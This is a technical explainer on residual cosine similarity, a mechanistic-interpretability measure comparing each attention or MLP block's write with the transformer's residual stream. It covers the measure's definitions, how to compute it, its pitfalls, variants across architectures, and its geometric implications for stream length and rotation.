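# Residual cosine similarity: measuring how attention and MLP blocks write to a transformer's residual stream

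## The residual stream and what each block adds to it

Residual cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. One vector is the model's running representation of a piece of text, and the other is the change that a single component makes to it. The value lies between −1 and 1. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that produce a model's behavior, use it as a quick indication of what the component does to the information it receives.

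A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In the largest GPT-2 model, the vocabulary has 50,257 entries and each vector has 1,600 numbers. The vector at each token position passes through a stack of layers, each of which changes it. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector into a score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

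The residual stream is the vector that the model keeps for each position, from the embedding to the last layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and the layers pass information to each other through it. Its width ranges from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

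### One layer, step by step

Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions using several heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes the weighted average of vectors derived from those positions, and maps the result back to the width of the stream. The block's output is the sum over its heads. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that expands it, typically to four times its width, applies a nonlinear function, and uses a second matrix to map the result back to the width of the stream.

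Most current models arrange the two blocks in what is called the pre-norm design. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, whose measurements of residual cosine similarity come up again later, write layer $l$ as four equations:

$$a_l = \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$

$$\hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l$$

$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{h}_l))$$

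$$h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream at the start of the layer. The attention block takes a normalized copy of $h_l$ and produces $a_l$, which the model adds to $h_l$ to get $\hat{h}_l$. The MLP block then takes a normalized copy of $\hat{h}_l$ and produces $m_l$, which the model adds to $\hat{h}_l$. The vector that a block adds is its write, and the stream just before the addition is its incoming stream. The incoming stream is therefore $h_l$ for the attention block and $\hat{h}_l$ for the MLP block. Formulas that hold for either block use $h$ for the incoming stream and $m$ for the write.

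Some models, such as Pythia, run the attention and MLP blocks of each layer in parallel rather than one after the other (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024, *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*), so the MLP block's input does not include the output of the same layer's attention block.

### Normalization

The function Norm in these equations keeps the numbers that enter a block within a steady range. The older version is LayerNorm. It subtracts from a vector $v$ the mean $\mu$ of its entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and a learned shift $\beta$ to each entry:

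$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v) = \gamma \odot \frac{v - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed to drop the subtraction of the mean. Their RMSNorm divides a vector with $d$ entries by its root mean square and applies a learned scale $g$:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(v) = g \odot \frac{v}{\mathrm{RMS}(v)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(v) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} v_i^2}$$

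RMSNorm has been found to perform comparably to LayerNorm with less computation. According to *Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026), most open-weight language models released after 2023 use RMSNorm, including the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm.

RMSNorm removes differences in length between vectors that point in the same direction. For example, the vector (3, 4) has a root mean square of about 3.54, so it becomes (0.85, 1.13) before the learned scale is applied. The vector (30, 40) is ten times as long and becomes the same vector. Before the learned parameters are applied, either kind of normalization gives a vector of length $\sqrt{d}$, which is 40 in a model with 1,600 dimensions, however long the stream has grown.

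A pre-norm block reads a normalized copy of the stream, but the model adds the block's output to the unnormalized stream. If the stream vector at every position were twice as long and pointed in the same direction, the block would produce the same output, and the model would add it to a vector twice as long.

The original 2017 transformer instead normalized after each addition, so the stream itself passed through Norm repeatedly. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* that this post-norm arrangement produces large gradients near the output at the start of training, which is why it needed a slow learning-rate warm-up. With the normalization moved inside the block and one extra normalization just before the prediction, the gradients are well behaved and the warm-up is unnecessary. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) describes pre-norm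 as the default in modern language models and names GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA as examples.

Some recent models are exceptions. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 and GLM-4 normalize both the input and the output of each block, while OLMo 2 normalizes only the output. All three normalize the output before adding it to the stream, so the stream is still a plain sum, and the write is the block's normalized output.

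### The stream as a sum of writes

Substituting the equations into each other gives the stream at any depth. After the first layer it is $h_1 = h_0 + a_0 + m_0$, where $h_0$ is the embedding. The second layer adds $a_1 + m_1$ to that, and so on. After $L$ layers the result is

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l)$$

The final stream is the embedding plus everything the blocks have written. In the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, this is a sum of 97 vectors at each position, one embedding and 96 writes. A layer's combined write is the stream after it minus the stream before it, $a_l + m_l = h_{l+1} - h_l$, so it is easy to record.

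Each write enters the sum with a fixed weight of one, as *ARLoop* (2026) notes. The models in that paper instead use Attention Residuals, which the Kimi Team introduced in 2026. This design replaces part of the plain sum with learned attention over earlier depths, so the equation above does not hold for these models without changes.

The sum is exact for ordinary pre-norm models, but it is easy to overinterpret. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the residual stream has a "deeply linear structure". The computer scientist John Hewitt objects to this description in his note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, where he asks what the stream is supposed to be linear in. It is trivially linear in the writes, because it is their sum, but it is not linear in the tokens or in the stream at an earlier layer, because each write is a nonlinear function of the block's input. The MLP contains a nonlinear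 function, and normalization divides by a quantity that depends on the whole vector.

Suppose an experimenter adds a vector $v$ to the stream after layer 10. Every block from layer 11 onward then receives a different input and produces a different write. The stream at layer 20 therefore changes by $v$ plus the changes in all the writes in between, and this total is generally not $v$ or a simple function of $v$.

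I think the objection is right, but it has little effect on residual cosine similarity, which compares two vectors from the same run of the model. For that run, the addition is exact. Hewitt's point matters when someone predicts what the model would have done if a write had been missing or different.

### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two vectors $x$ and $y$ is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

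$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

The dot product multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

An incoming stream $h = (3, 4)$ and a write $m = (5, 0)$ both have length 5. Their dot product is 3·5 + 4·0 = 15, so their cosine similarity is 15/25 = 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. The write (−5, 0) gives −0.6, and the write (−4, 3) gives 0 because its dot product with $h$ is −12 + 12 = 0.

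Shrinking the first write to a tenth of its size, (0.5, 0), reduces the dot product to 1.5 and the product of the lengths to 2.5, so the cosine is still 0.6. But the original write changes the stream from (3, 4) to (8, 4), rotating it by about 27 degrees, while the smaller one changes it to (3.5, 4), rotating it by only about 4 degrees. Cosine similarity does not depend on the write's length, so to know how much a write changes the stream, we also need to measure its length.

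### Features, superposition and two common tools

Interpretability researchers usually want to know what the stream contains, which they describe in terms of features. A feature here is a direction in the stream that represents one property of the input, such as the text being in French. The stream is then roughly a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its property is present. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this picture as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, because some features don't correspond to a single direction.

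Superposition means storing more features than the stream has dimensions. The feature directions then cannot all be at right angles, so an active feature looks a little like some inactive ones. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using small networks trained on artificial data. Some of these networks fitted five features into two dimensions when each feature was rarely active. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress.

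The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, giving the next-token prediction the model would make if it stopped there. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* and found that in GPT-2 these predictions often come close to the final one well before the last layer. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that the lens shows information present at a layer, which the model may not use.

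Skipping a layer means leaving out both of its writes, so that $h_{l+1} = h_l$, and running the rest of the model on the result. Lad and colleagues found that this does little harm in the middle of the stack but a lot at the first layer. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) reports that for 21 of the 31 layers tested in LLaMA-2-7B, removing that layer alone raises perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, by less than 0.5.

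### What a write can do

Because a block can only add to the stream, information persists unless a later layer actively deletes it, as Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021. A layer can delete a vector by adding its negative. They saw hints that some components do this. Certain MLP neurons had input and output weights with a very negative cosine similarity, so they would respond to a direction by writing its opposite. Barez and colleagues instead describe MLP blocks mainly as sources of new directions. A block could also write more of a direction that the stream already contains.

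The architecture's equations allow all of this, but they don't determine which of it a particular block does on a particular token. Residual cosine similarity is an attempt to tell from the two vectors alone whether a block strengthens what is already in the stream, weakens it, or adds something else.

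## How the measure is defined and computed

Residual cosine similarity comes in three versions, one for each of the two blocks and one for the whole layer. In the notation of the layer equations, with the layer index left out, they are

$$c_{\text{attn}} = \cos(a,\; h) \qquad c_{\text{MLP}} = \cos(m,\; h + a) \qquad c_{\text{layer}} = \cos(a + m,\; h)$$

Each formula compares a write with its incoming stream, which for the MLP block already includes the attention write.

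The whole-layer value can be clearly positive even when neither block's value is, so it is not an average of the two. For example, if $h = (10, 0)$, $a = (0, 5)$ and $m = (1, -4)$, the attention write is at right angles to the stream and its cosine is 0. The MLP block's incoming stream is then (10, 5), and its cosine is −10/(4.12 × 11.18), or about −0.22. But the combined write is (1, 1), which has a cosine of about 0.71 with (10, 0), because the MLP block cancels most of the attention write and adds a small component along the stream.

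### Where the measure and its name come from

Csordás and colleagues set out the three formulas in May 2025. They had already compared the length of each write with that of its incoming stream in Llama 3.1 70B, and they used the cosine to learn more about what the writes contribute. Assuming that features are orthogonal to each other, they interpreted a value of zero as writing a new feature, a negative value as erasing features, and a positive value as strengthening an existing feature. They warned in a footnote that superposition may break this assumption, and that new features do not show up in the cosine when a write also strengthens or erases old ones.

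*Deja Vu* (2023), a paper on running language models more efficiently, measured this cosine before Csordás and colleagues did. It reported values near 0 between the incoming stream and the blocks' writes in Meta's OPT models, while explaining why the stream changes so slowly from layer to layer. Csordás and colleagues later added the interpretation of the sign.

In December 2025, Hu, Zhou and Zhang applied the three formulas to Qwen2.5 models in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* and named the result residual cosine similarity. They described positive values as amplification and kept "erasure" for negative ones. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization*, a reinforcement learning paper by Tan, Wang and colleagues from the same month, uses the measure in an appendix and credits Hu and colleagues for it. It gives the formulas for the attention and MLP blocks but not for the whole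 layer, and it replaces "erasure" with "suppression".

"Suppression" is the more cautious word, since a write can weaken a direction in the stream without removing it. However, both later versions are less cautious than the original in one way, because they omit its condition that features must be orthogonal.

This measure is easy to confuse with two other cosines. Csordás and colleagues also computed the cosine between the residual stream at one layer and at the next, which is often close to 1. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) uses the cosine between the writes of two different layers.

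### Incoming or resulting stream

Hu and colleagues describe the comparison vector as the "resulting residual state", but their formulas use the incoming state. The formulas and layer equations match those of Csordás and colleagues, so the error is in the wording. A reader who followed the wording would compute a different quantity.

To see how different the result is, let $h$ and $m$ again stand for the incoming stream and the write of any block. Let $c$ be their cosine, and let $r = \lVert m \rVert / \lVert h \rVert$ be the relative norm, the length of the write divided by the length of the incoming stream. The dot product of the write with the resulting stream is

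$$m \cdot (h + m) = m \cdot h + \lVert m \rVert^2 = r\,\lVert h \rVert^2 (c + r)$$

and the squared length of the resulting stream is

$$\lVert h + m \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 (1 + 2rc + r^2)$$

Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives

$$\cos(m,\; h + m) = \frac{r + c}{\sqrt{1 + 2rc + r^2}}$$

The numerator has an extra $r$ because the resulting stream contains the write, and the write has a cosine of 1 with itself. The table shows the cosine with the resulting stream for several values of $c$ and $r$.

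| Cosine with the incoming stream, $c$ | $r = 0.1$ | $r = 0.3$ | $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.21 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| −0.1 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

At a relative norm of 0.3, an orthogonal write has a cosine of 0.29 with the resulting stream, and a write that slightly opposes the stream has a cosine of 0.20, so both would look like amplification. In general, this cosine is positive whenever $c > -r$, so it is negative only when a write opposes the stream strongly for its size.

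The error can also create a trend across layers. Suppose every write in a model is orthogonal to its incoming stream, and the relative norm falls from 0.3 in the early layers to 0.1 in the late ones. The correct cosine is 0 in every layer, but the cosine with the resulting stream falls from 0.29 to 0.10, which looks like amplification that fades with depth. Relative norms fall in real models too. Csordás and colleagues, for example, found a sharp drop near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B.

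This mistake is easy to make in code. Software that records a layer's output returns the resulting stream, so an index that is off by one produces the wrong cosine without any warning. Someone who has only the cosine with the resulting stream, $c'$, can still recover the correct value from the ratio $q = \lVert m \rVert / \lVert h + m \rVert$:

$$c = \frac{c' - q}{\sqrt{1 - 2qc' + q^2}}$$

### From one run of the model to a curve

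The measurement needs no training and no intervention, only a record of the vectors from an ordinary run. For a sequential pre-norm model the procedure is:

```
for each prompt:
    run the model once
    for each layer l and token position t:
        h = residual stream at the start of the layer
        a = vector the model adds after the attention block
        m = vector the model adds after the MLP block
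        c_attn[l, t]  = cos(a, h)
        c_mlp[l, t]   = cos(m, h + a)
        c_layer[l, t] = cos(a + m, h)
for each layer l:
    average each of the three over the chosen tokens and prompts
```

Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers, so this gives 192 cosines per token. As a check on the recording, $h + a + m$ should equal the next layer's $h$, apart from rounding.

Recording each write directly is more accurate than subtracting one stream state from the next, because the stream is rounded after each write. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 0.5 between 64 and 128. If an entry of the stream is 100 and the write adds 0.2, the stored sum is still 100, and subtraction gives 0. Subtraction also fails at the last layer if the software returns the final stream only after the final normalization.

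The vector $h$ in the procedure is the residual stream itself, not the normalized copy that the block reads. The two can point in different directions. For example, if $h = (3, 4)$ and the block writes $m = (-4, 3)$, the cosine between them is 0. If RMSNorm has a learned scale of $(2, 1)$, the normalized copy points along $(6, 4)$, and its cosine with $m$ is −0.33.

Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs*, also had to choose between raw and normalized vectors. They trained structural probes, which are linear maps that recover a sentence's grammatical structure from the residual stream. They found that the choice made almost no difference to their probes in GPT-2, but this result does not carry over to cosines. A probe can learn to compensate for every step of LayerNorm except the division by the standard deviation, which differs from token to token.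 That division has no effect on a cosine, but subtracting the mean, applying the learned scale and adding the learned shift can each change it.

In a model with LayerNorm, it can make sense to subtract each vector's mean from its entries before taking the cosine. LayerNorm removes that mean before every block and the output layer, so it changes the raw cosine but not what the model computes. The centered cosine is a slightly different measure and needs its own label.

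#### Averaging

The procedure computes a cosine for each token and then averages the cosines. Joining the tokens' vectors end to end and taking a single cosine would give more weight to tokens with long vectors. Suppose one token has a stream vector of length 100, a write of length 10 and a cosine of 0.5, and another has a stream vector of length 10, a write of length 3 and a cosine of −0.5. The average cosine is 0, but the cosine of the joined vectors is 0.46, because the first token dominates the dot product.

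The choice of tokens matters too. Csordás and colleagues report averages over ten random problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. Their paper does not specify which token positions enter the average or whether long problems count for more than short ones, but anyone reproducing the curves can check the published code for these choices. Hu and colleagues used GSM8K along with an easier and a harder set of questions, and they do not specify the positions either. Tan and colleagues averaged the entropy of intermediate predictions over all the tokens that the model generated, but they do not state whether they did the same for the cosines.

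Weighting alone can change the conclusion. If the cosine similarity averages 0.10 over a problem with 100 tokens and −0.10 over a problem with 300 tokens, the mean over problems is 0 and the mean over tokens is −0.05. Reproducing a published curve requires the prompts, the token positions and the weighting.

Hu and colleagues also reduced the curves to a single number, the model's effective depth. They averaged the attention, MLP and whole-layer values at each layer, and defined effective depth as the point where this average changes from negative to positive. The three values are not independent, because the whole-layer value comes from the same attention and MLP writes as the other two.

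### Other architectures

The formulas above assume a pre-norm model with one stream, in which the MLP block runs after the attention block. For other designs, the analyst has to decide which vector to treat as the write and which as the incoming stream.

| Design | Examples | Write | Incoming stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel blocks | GPT-J, Pythia | Output of the block | $h$ for both blocks |
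| Normalized output | OLMo 2, Gemma 2 | Output of the block after its normalization | $h$ for attention, $h + a$ for the MLP |
| Post-norm | BERT, RoBERTa | Output of the block | Stream before the addition and the normalization |
| Several streams | Hyper-connections | Output of the block times a weight for each stream | Each stream after mixing |

**Parallel blocks.** GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, runs its two blocks in parallel, as Pythia does. Vigneaux and colleagues write its layer as

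$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \mathrm{Attention}_l(u_l) + \mathrm{MLP}_l(u_l), \qquad u_l = \mathrm{Norm}(h_l)$$

This computation never produces the vector $h + a$, so the MLP formula should be $\cos(m, h)$. A script written for Llama would still run on GPT-J but would return $\cos(m, h + a)$. With the vectors from the start of this section, the script would return −0.22 instead of the correct 0.24. The whole-layer formula stays the same.

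**Normalized output.** In OLMo 2, where the write is the block's normalized output, the attention step is

$$\hat{h}_l = h_l + \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathrm{Attention}_l(h_l))$$

A recording taken at the attention module's output misses the normalization, whose learned scale can change the vector's direction, as in the example with the scale (2, 1). RMSNorm also evens out the lengths of the vectors, so the length of a write depends mainly on the learned scale and only weakly on the token. This changes what the relative norm can show. These effects are relevant here because Csordás and colleagues added OLMo 2 to their analysis in the conference version of their paper.

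**Post-norm models.** In BERT and RoBERTa, the attention step is

$$\hat{h}_l = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_l + \mathrm{Attention}_l(h_l))$$

The cosine between the attention output and $h_l$ still has a clear meaning when the two are added. But the stream is no longer a sum of writes, and the difference between successive states is not a write. The whole-layer formula has no direct equivalent either, because a normalization comes between the attention and MLP writes.

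Using the difference anyway biases the measure toward negative values. Vigneaux and colleagues note that normalization keeps the length of a post-norm stream bounded. Suppose it restores the stream's original length after each addition, and the write is orthogonal to the stream with a relative norm of 0.3. The addition turns the stream by 16.7 degrees, and the normalization shrinks it back to its original length. The difference between the new and old streams then has a cosine of about −0.15 with the old stream, even though the write's own cosine is 0. In general, a turn through an angle $\theta$ at constant length gives a cosine of $-\sin(\theta/2)$, so every such change would look like suppression.

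**Several streams.** Hyper-connections replace the single stream with several parallel ones, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, at each token position. A block reads a weighted combination of them and produces one output $y$. The model then mixes the streams and adds a multiple of $y$ to each:

$$x_i' = \sum_{j} W_{ij}\, x_j + b_i\, y$$

A block has $n$ residual cosine similarities, one for each stream. For stream $i$, the write is $b_i y$, where $y$ is the block's output. The incoming stream is the mixture $\sum_j W_{ij} x_j$, because the model adds the write to that mixture. A negative weight $b_i$ reverses the sign of the cosine, so the same output can align with one stream and oppose another that points the same way. Comparing $y$ with the combination of streams that the block reads gives one number per block, but this number measures how the block's output relates to its input, not how the write affects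 any stream.

*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge) presents a design that stores the residual stream's length and direction separately. Its layers act only on the direction, which they turn by controlled orthogonal rotations. An update at right angles to the current direction has a residual cosine similarity of 0 whatever the layer computes, so the measure cannot distinguish layers. If the update is instead taken as the new direction minus the old one, the similarity is $-\sin(\theta/2)$, a negative number that depends only on the rotation angle $\theta$.

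## What the angle implies for the stream's length and direction

The cosine between a write and its incoming stream, together with the relative norm $r$, gives the stream's new length and the angle through which the stream turns. The formulas below hold for one write at one token position, or for a whole layer if $m$ stands for the layer's combined write.

### Parallel and orthogonal parts

Every write splits in exactly one way into a part along the incoming stream and a part at right angles to it:

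$$m = \alpha h + m_\perp, \qquad \alpha = \frac{m \cdot h}{\lVert h \rVert^2}$$

The parallel part is $\alpha h$ and the orthogonal part is $m_\perp$. The number $\alpha$ is the parallel coefficient. Since $m \cdot h = \lVert m \rVert \lVert h \rVert c$, dividing by $\lVert h \rVert^2$ gives

$$\alpha = rc$$

Adding the write to the stream then gives

$$h + m = (1 + \alpha)h + m_\perp$$

The parallel part rescales the incoming stream by $1 + \alpha$, and the orthogonal part shifts it perpendicular to its original direction. *Revisiting Residual Connections* (Oh, Cho and colleagues, 2025) uses this split for image-recognition networks, and *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition* (He, Zhang and Yan, 2026) uses it for language models. *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (2026) calls the two parts radial and tangential. In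 the paper by Figliolia and Millidge, $\alpha$ is instead a trained number that limits the size of a layer's update.

In the earlier example, $h = (3, 4)$ and $m = (5, 0)$, so $r = 1$ and $c = 0.6$. The parallel coefficient is 0.6, so the parallel part of the write is (1.8, 2.4), with length 3, and the orthogonal part is (3.2, −2.4), with length 4. The write itself has length 5.

The parallel part has length $|c|\,\lVert m \rVert$ and the orthogonal part has length $\sqrt{1 - c^2}\,\lVert m \rVert$. By Pythagoras's theorem, their squares add up to the squared length of the write, so the parallel share of that squared length is $c^2$. At $c = \pm 0.1$, the parallel share is 1% and the other 99% is orthogonal. The parallel share rises to 9% at ±0.3, 25% at ±0.5, and 50% at about ±0.71.

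Labels such as "amplification" and "suppression" describe only the part of a write that is parallel to the stream. When the cosine is 0.1, the orthogonal part is about ten times as long.

He and colleagues divide the length of a write's parallel part by the length of its orthogonal part, which gives $|c|/\sqrt{1 - c^2}$. A ratio of 0.1 corresponds to a cosine of about ±0.1, and a ratio of 1 to about ±0.71. They report substantial parallel parts at several depths in Qwen3 models during text generation. Their ratio has no sign, so it does not distinguish writes that reinforce the stream from writes that oppose it.

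The parallel coefficient can also rank writes differently from the cosine. A write with $c = 0.5$ and $r = 0.05$ has $\alpha = 0.025$, while a write with $c = 0.1$ and $r = 0.5$ has $\alpha = 0.05$. The second write has the lower cosine but rescales the stream twice as much.

A negative coefficient $\alpha$ shows how close a write comes to erasing the incoming stream. Erasing it entirely requires $\alpha = -1$, which leaves only the part of the write orthogonal to the stream. Since $c$ cannot be lower than −1, such a write must be at least as long as the stream, and at $c = -0.1$ it must be ten times as long. A write with $c = -0.1$ and $r = 0.2$ has $\alpha = -0.02$, so it removes 2% of the incoming stream. A block needs a much shorter write to remove a single feature that makes up a small part of the stream.

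### The new length

The new length is the square root of the squared length derived earlier:

$$\lVert h + m \rVert = \lVert h \rVert \sqrt{1 + 2rc + r^2}$$

The stream becomes shorter only if $2rc + r^2$ is negative, which means

$$c < -\frac{r}{2}$$

A write with a negative cosine can still lengthen the stream. At a relative norm of 0.5, for example, a write with a cosine of −0.1 makes the stream 7.2% longer, because its orthogonal part adds more length than its parallel part removes.

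The size of a negative cosine also limits how much a write can shorten the stream, however large the write is. The new length is smallest when $r = -c$, where it equals $\lVert h \rVert\sqrt{1 - c^2}$. A write with a cosine of −0.1 can shorten the stream by at most 0.5%, and a write with a cosine of −0.3 by at most 4.6%.

The stream gets longer with depth unless writes oppose it strongly enough for their size. *GeoNorm* (2026) describes this growth as typical of pre-norm models. Figliolia and Millidge consider a simple case where the stream starts at length 1 and every write has length 1 and is orthogonal to the stream. After $l$ writes the stream has length $\sqrt{1 + l}$, so 99 writes bring it to 10. If all the writes pointed in the stream's direction instead, they would bring it to 100.

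In the orthogonal case, the relative norm of write number $l$ is $1/\sqrt{l}$. It falls from 1 at the first write to 0.1 at the hundredth even though every write has the same length, so a falling relative norm does not mean that later blocks write shorter vectors. Csordás and colleagues point out that the writes in an untrained model have equal expected lengths because normalization precedes every block. Training can make later writes longer, but weight decay, a penalty on large weights, discourages this. In Llama 3.1 70B, they found that the stream grew rapidly and the writes more slowly.

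### How far the stream turns

The new stream extends $(1 + rc)\lVert h \rVert$ along the old direction and $r\sqrt{1 - c^2}\,\lVert h \rVert$ at right angles to it. The angle $\theta$ between the old and new streams therefore satisfies

$$\tan\theta = \frac{r\sqrt{1 - c^2}}{1 + rc}$$

If $1 + rc$ is negative, the angle is greater than 90 degrees, and code needs the two-argument arctangent to compute it correctly. A purely parallel write leaves the stream's direction unchanged if $\alpha$ is above −1 and reverses it if $\alpha$ is below −1. *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* states the same condition for radial updates.

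The table shows three writes that are each a fifth as long as the incoming stream.

| $c$ | $\alpha$ | Change in length | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | +3.9% | 11.0° |
| 0 | 0 | +2.0% | 11.3° |
| −0.1 | −0.02 | 0% | 11.5° |

All three writes turn the stream by almost the same angle, although the first would usually be read as amplifying, the second as adding something new and the third as suppressing. The third write turns the stream the most because its negative cosine slightly reduces the component along the old direction. It leaves the length unchanged because its cosine, −0.1, is exactly $-r/2$.

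For any $r$ below 1, the turn has a maximum. If the cosine varies while the write's length stays fixed, the tip of the new stream moves over a sphere of radius $r\lVert h \rVert$ around the tip of the old one. The turn is largest when the new stream is tangent to this sphere, which happens at $c = -r$ and gives $\sin\theta = r$. At a relative norm of 0.2, the maximum is about 11.5 degrees. Only a cosine far from zero makes the turn much smaller. At $c = 0.9$, for example, it is 4.2 degrees.

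*Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) derives the same formula for a network's weights and an optimizer's update to them. It notes that the conventional estimate of the turn assumes $c = 0$. For a small orthogonal write, that estimate is $r$ in radians. The estimate works well for the residual stream when the cosine is near ±0.1, since an $r$ of 0.2 gives 0.2 radians, or 11.5 degrees.

The turn depends strongly on relative norm, so a growing stream becomes harder to turn. Figliolia and Millidge trained ordinary pre-norm models with 18 to 40 layers and found that the sum of the angles through which the stream turned grew more slowly than the number of layers. Their simple case with equal orthogonal writes would give the same pattern, because the $l$-th write turns the stream by about $1/\sqrt{l}$ radians. Four times as many writes therefore only roughly double the total. Their deeper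 models were also narrower, so the comparison does not isolate depth.

### What the next block receives

In a pre-norm model, a purely parallel write has almost no effect on what the next block writes. It changes the stream from $h$ to $(1 + \alpha)h$, and normalization removes the factor $1 + \alpha$ as long as $\alpha$ is above −1. The next block therefore receives the same input, apart from the effect of a small constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. Attention blocks at later positions also read a normalized copy, so the rescaling does not affect them either.

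The parallel write still affects how far later writes turn the stream. If the next block's write would have had relative norm $r'$, it now has relative norm $r'/(1 + \alpha)$. For example, an orthogonal write with a relative norm of 0.2 turns the stream by 11.3 degrees. If a parallel write with $\alpha = 0.25$ comes first, the relative norm falls to 0.16 and the turn to 9.1 degrees. With $\alpha = -0.25$, they rise to 0.27 and 14.9 degrees.

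"Amplification" here means only that a positive parallel part multiplies everything in the stream by the same factor. It does not strengthen one feature relative to another, but it does make the existing contents harder for later writes to change. A negative parallel part makes them easier to change.

One parallel part with $\alpha = 0.02$, as in the table, reduces the next turn only from 11.3 to 11.1 degrees. But the factors multiply, so twenty such parts in a row would lengthen the stream by 49% and reduce the relative norm of the next write by a third.

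*FPTQuant* (2025) notes that the output layer also begins with a normalization that removes the stream's length. If the last block wrote only parallel to the stream, the next-token probabilities would therefore stay practically the same.

Stream length also differs between tokens. Suppose a block writes a vector of length 10, orthogonal to the stream, at two positions where the stream has lengths 50 and 200. The cosine is 0 at both positions, but the first stream turns by 11.3 degrees and the second by 2.9. Figliolia and Millidge argue that a pre-norm block cannot correct for this difference, because normalization removes the stream's length from the block's input. The block can match the size of its writes to the stream's length only on average across tokens.

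An experiment on text-to-image models gives some evidence that longer streams turn less. In *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) studied a method that teaches a model a new concept by learning one new embedding. The learned embeddings often had lengths above 20, compared with about 0.4 for ordinary vocabulary entries. For these embeddings, the stream in the model's text encoder turned by an average of 21.33 degrees per layer. When the researchers fixed the length at an ordinary value and learned only the direction, the average was 33.52 degrees.

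The two methods also learned different directions, so length may not explain the whole gap. The gap is much smaller than a fifty-fold difference in length might suggest. This is probably because the blocks' writes soon outweigh a short embedding, so the two streams' lengths do not keep their initial ratio.

Kim and colleagues also proved a limit on the total turn. Let $S$ be the sum of the greatest lengths that the writes can have. If the embedding is longer than $S$, the angle between the embedding and the final stream is at most

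$$\frac{\pi}{2} \cdot \frac{S}{\lVert h_0 \rVert - S}$$

For an embedding ten times as long as $S$, this is 10 degrees, however many layers the model has.

A parallel write leaves the next block's input unchanged only if that block normalizes its input. OLMo 2 normalizes only the output of each block, so a parallel write changes what the next block receives. Even in a pre-norm model, the argument holds exactly only for purely parallel writes. Most writes also have an orthogonal part, which changes the next block's input. Measuring how much each part matters requires experiments that run models without one or the other.

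### Why neighbouring stream states are so similar

The cosine between the stream before and after a write is the cosine of the turn $\theta$. The dot product $h \cdot (h + m)$ equals $\lVert h \rVert^2(1 + rc)$, and dividing by the two lengths gives

$$\cos(h,\; h + m) = \frac{1 + rc}{\sqrt{1 + 2rc + r^2}}$$

| Cosine of the write with the stream, $c$ | $r = 0.1$ | $r = 0.2$ | $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
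| −0.5 | 0.996 | 0.982 | 0.500 |
| −0.1 | 0.995 | 0.980 | 0.671 |
| 0 | 0.995 | 0.981 | 0.707 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.981 | 0.742 |
| 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.988 | 0.866 |

For small writes, the similarity stays close to 1 whatever $c$ is. The sine of the turn cannot exceed $r$, so the similarity is at least $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$, which is 0.995 at $r = 0.1$ and 0.980 at $r = 0.2$. The similarity of neighbouring states therefore gives almost no information about whether a small write reinforces or opposes the stream.

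This formula predicts high similarity when writes are short, and measurements in several models show it. *Deja Vu* reports similarities above 0.95 between consecutive layers in seven sizes of OPT, and about 0.99 from the second layer onward in OPT-175B. The first layer, where the writes are longer relative to the stream, changes the direction most.

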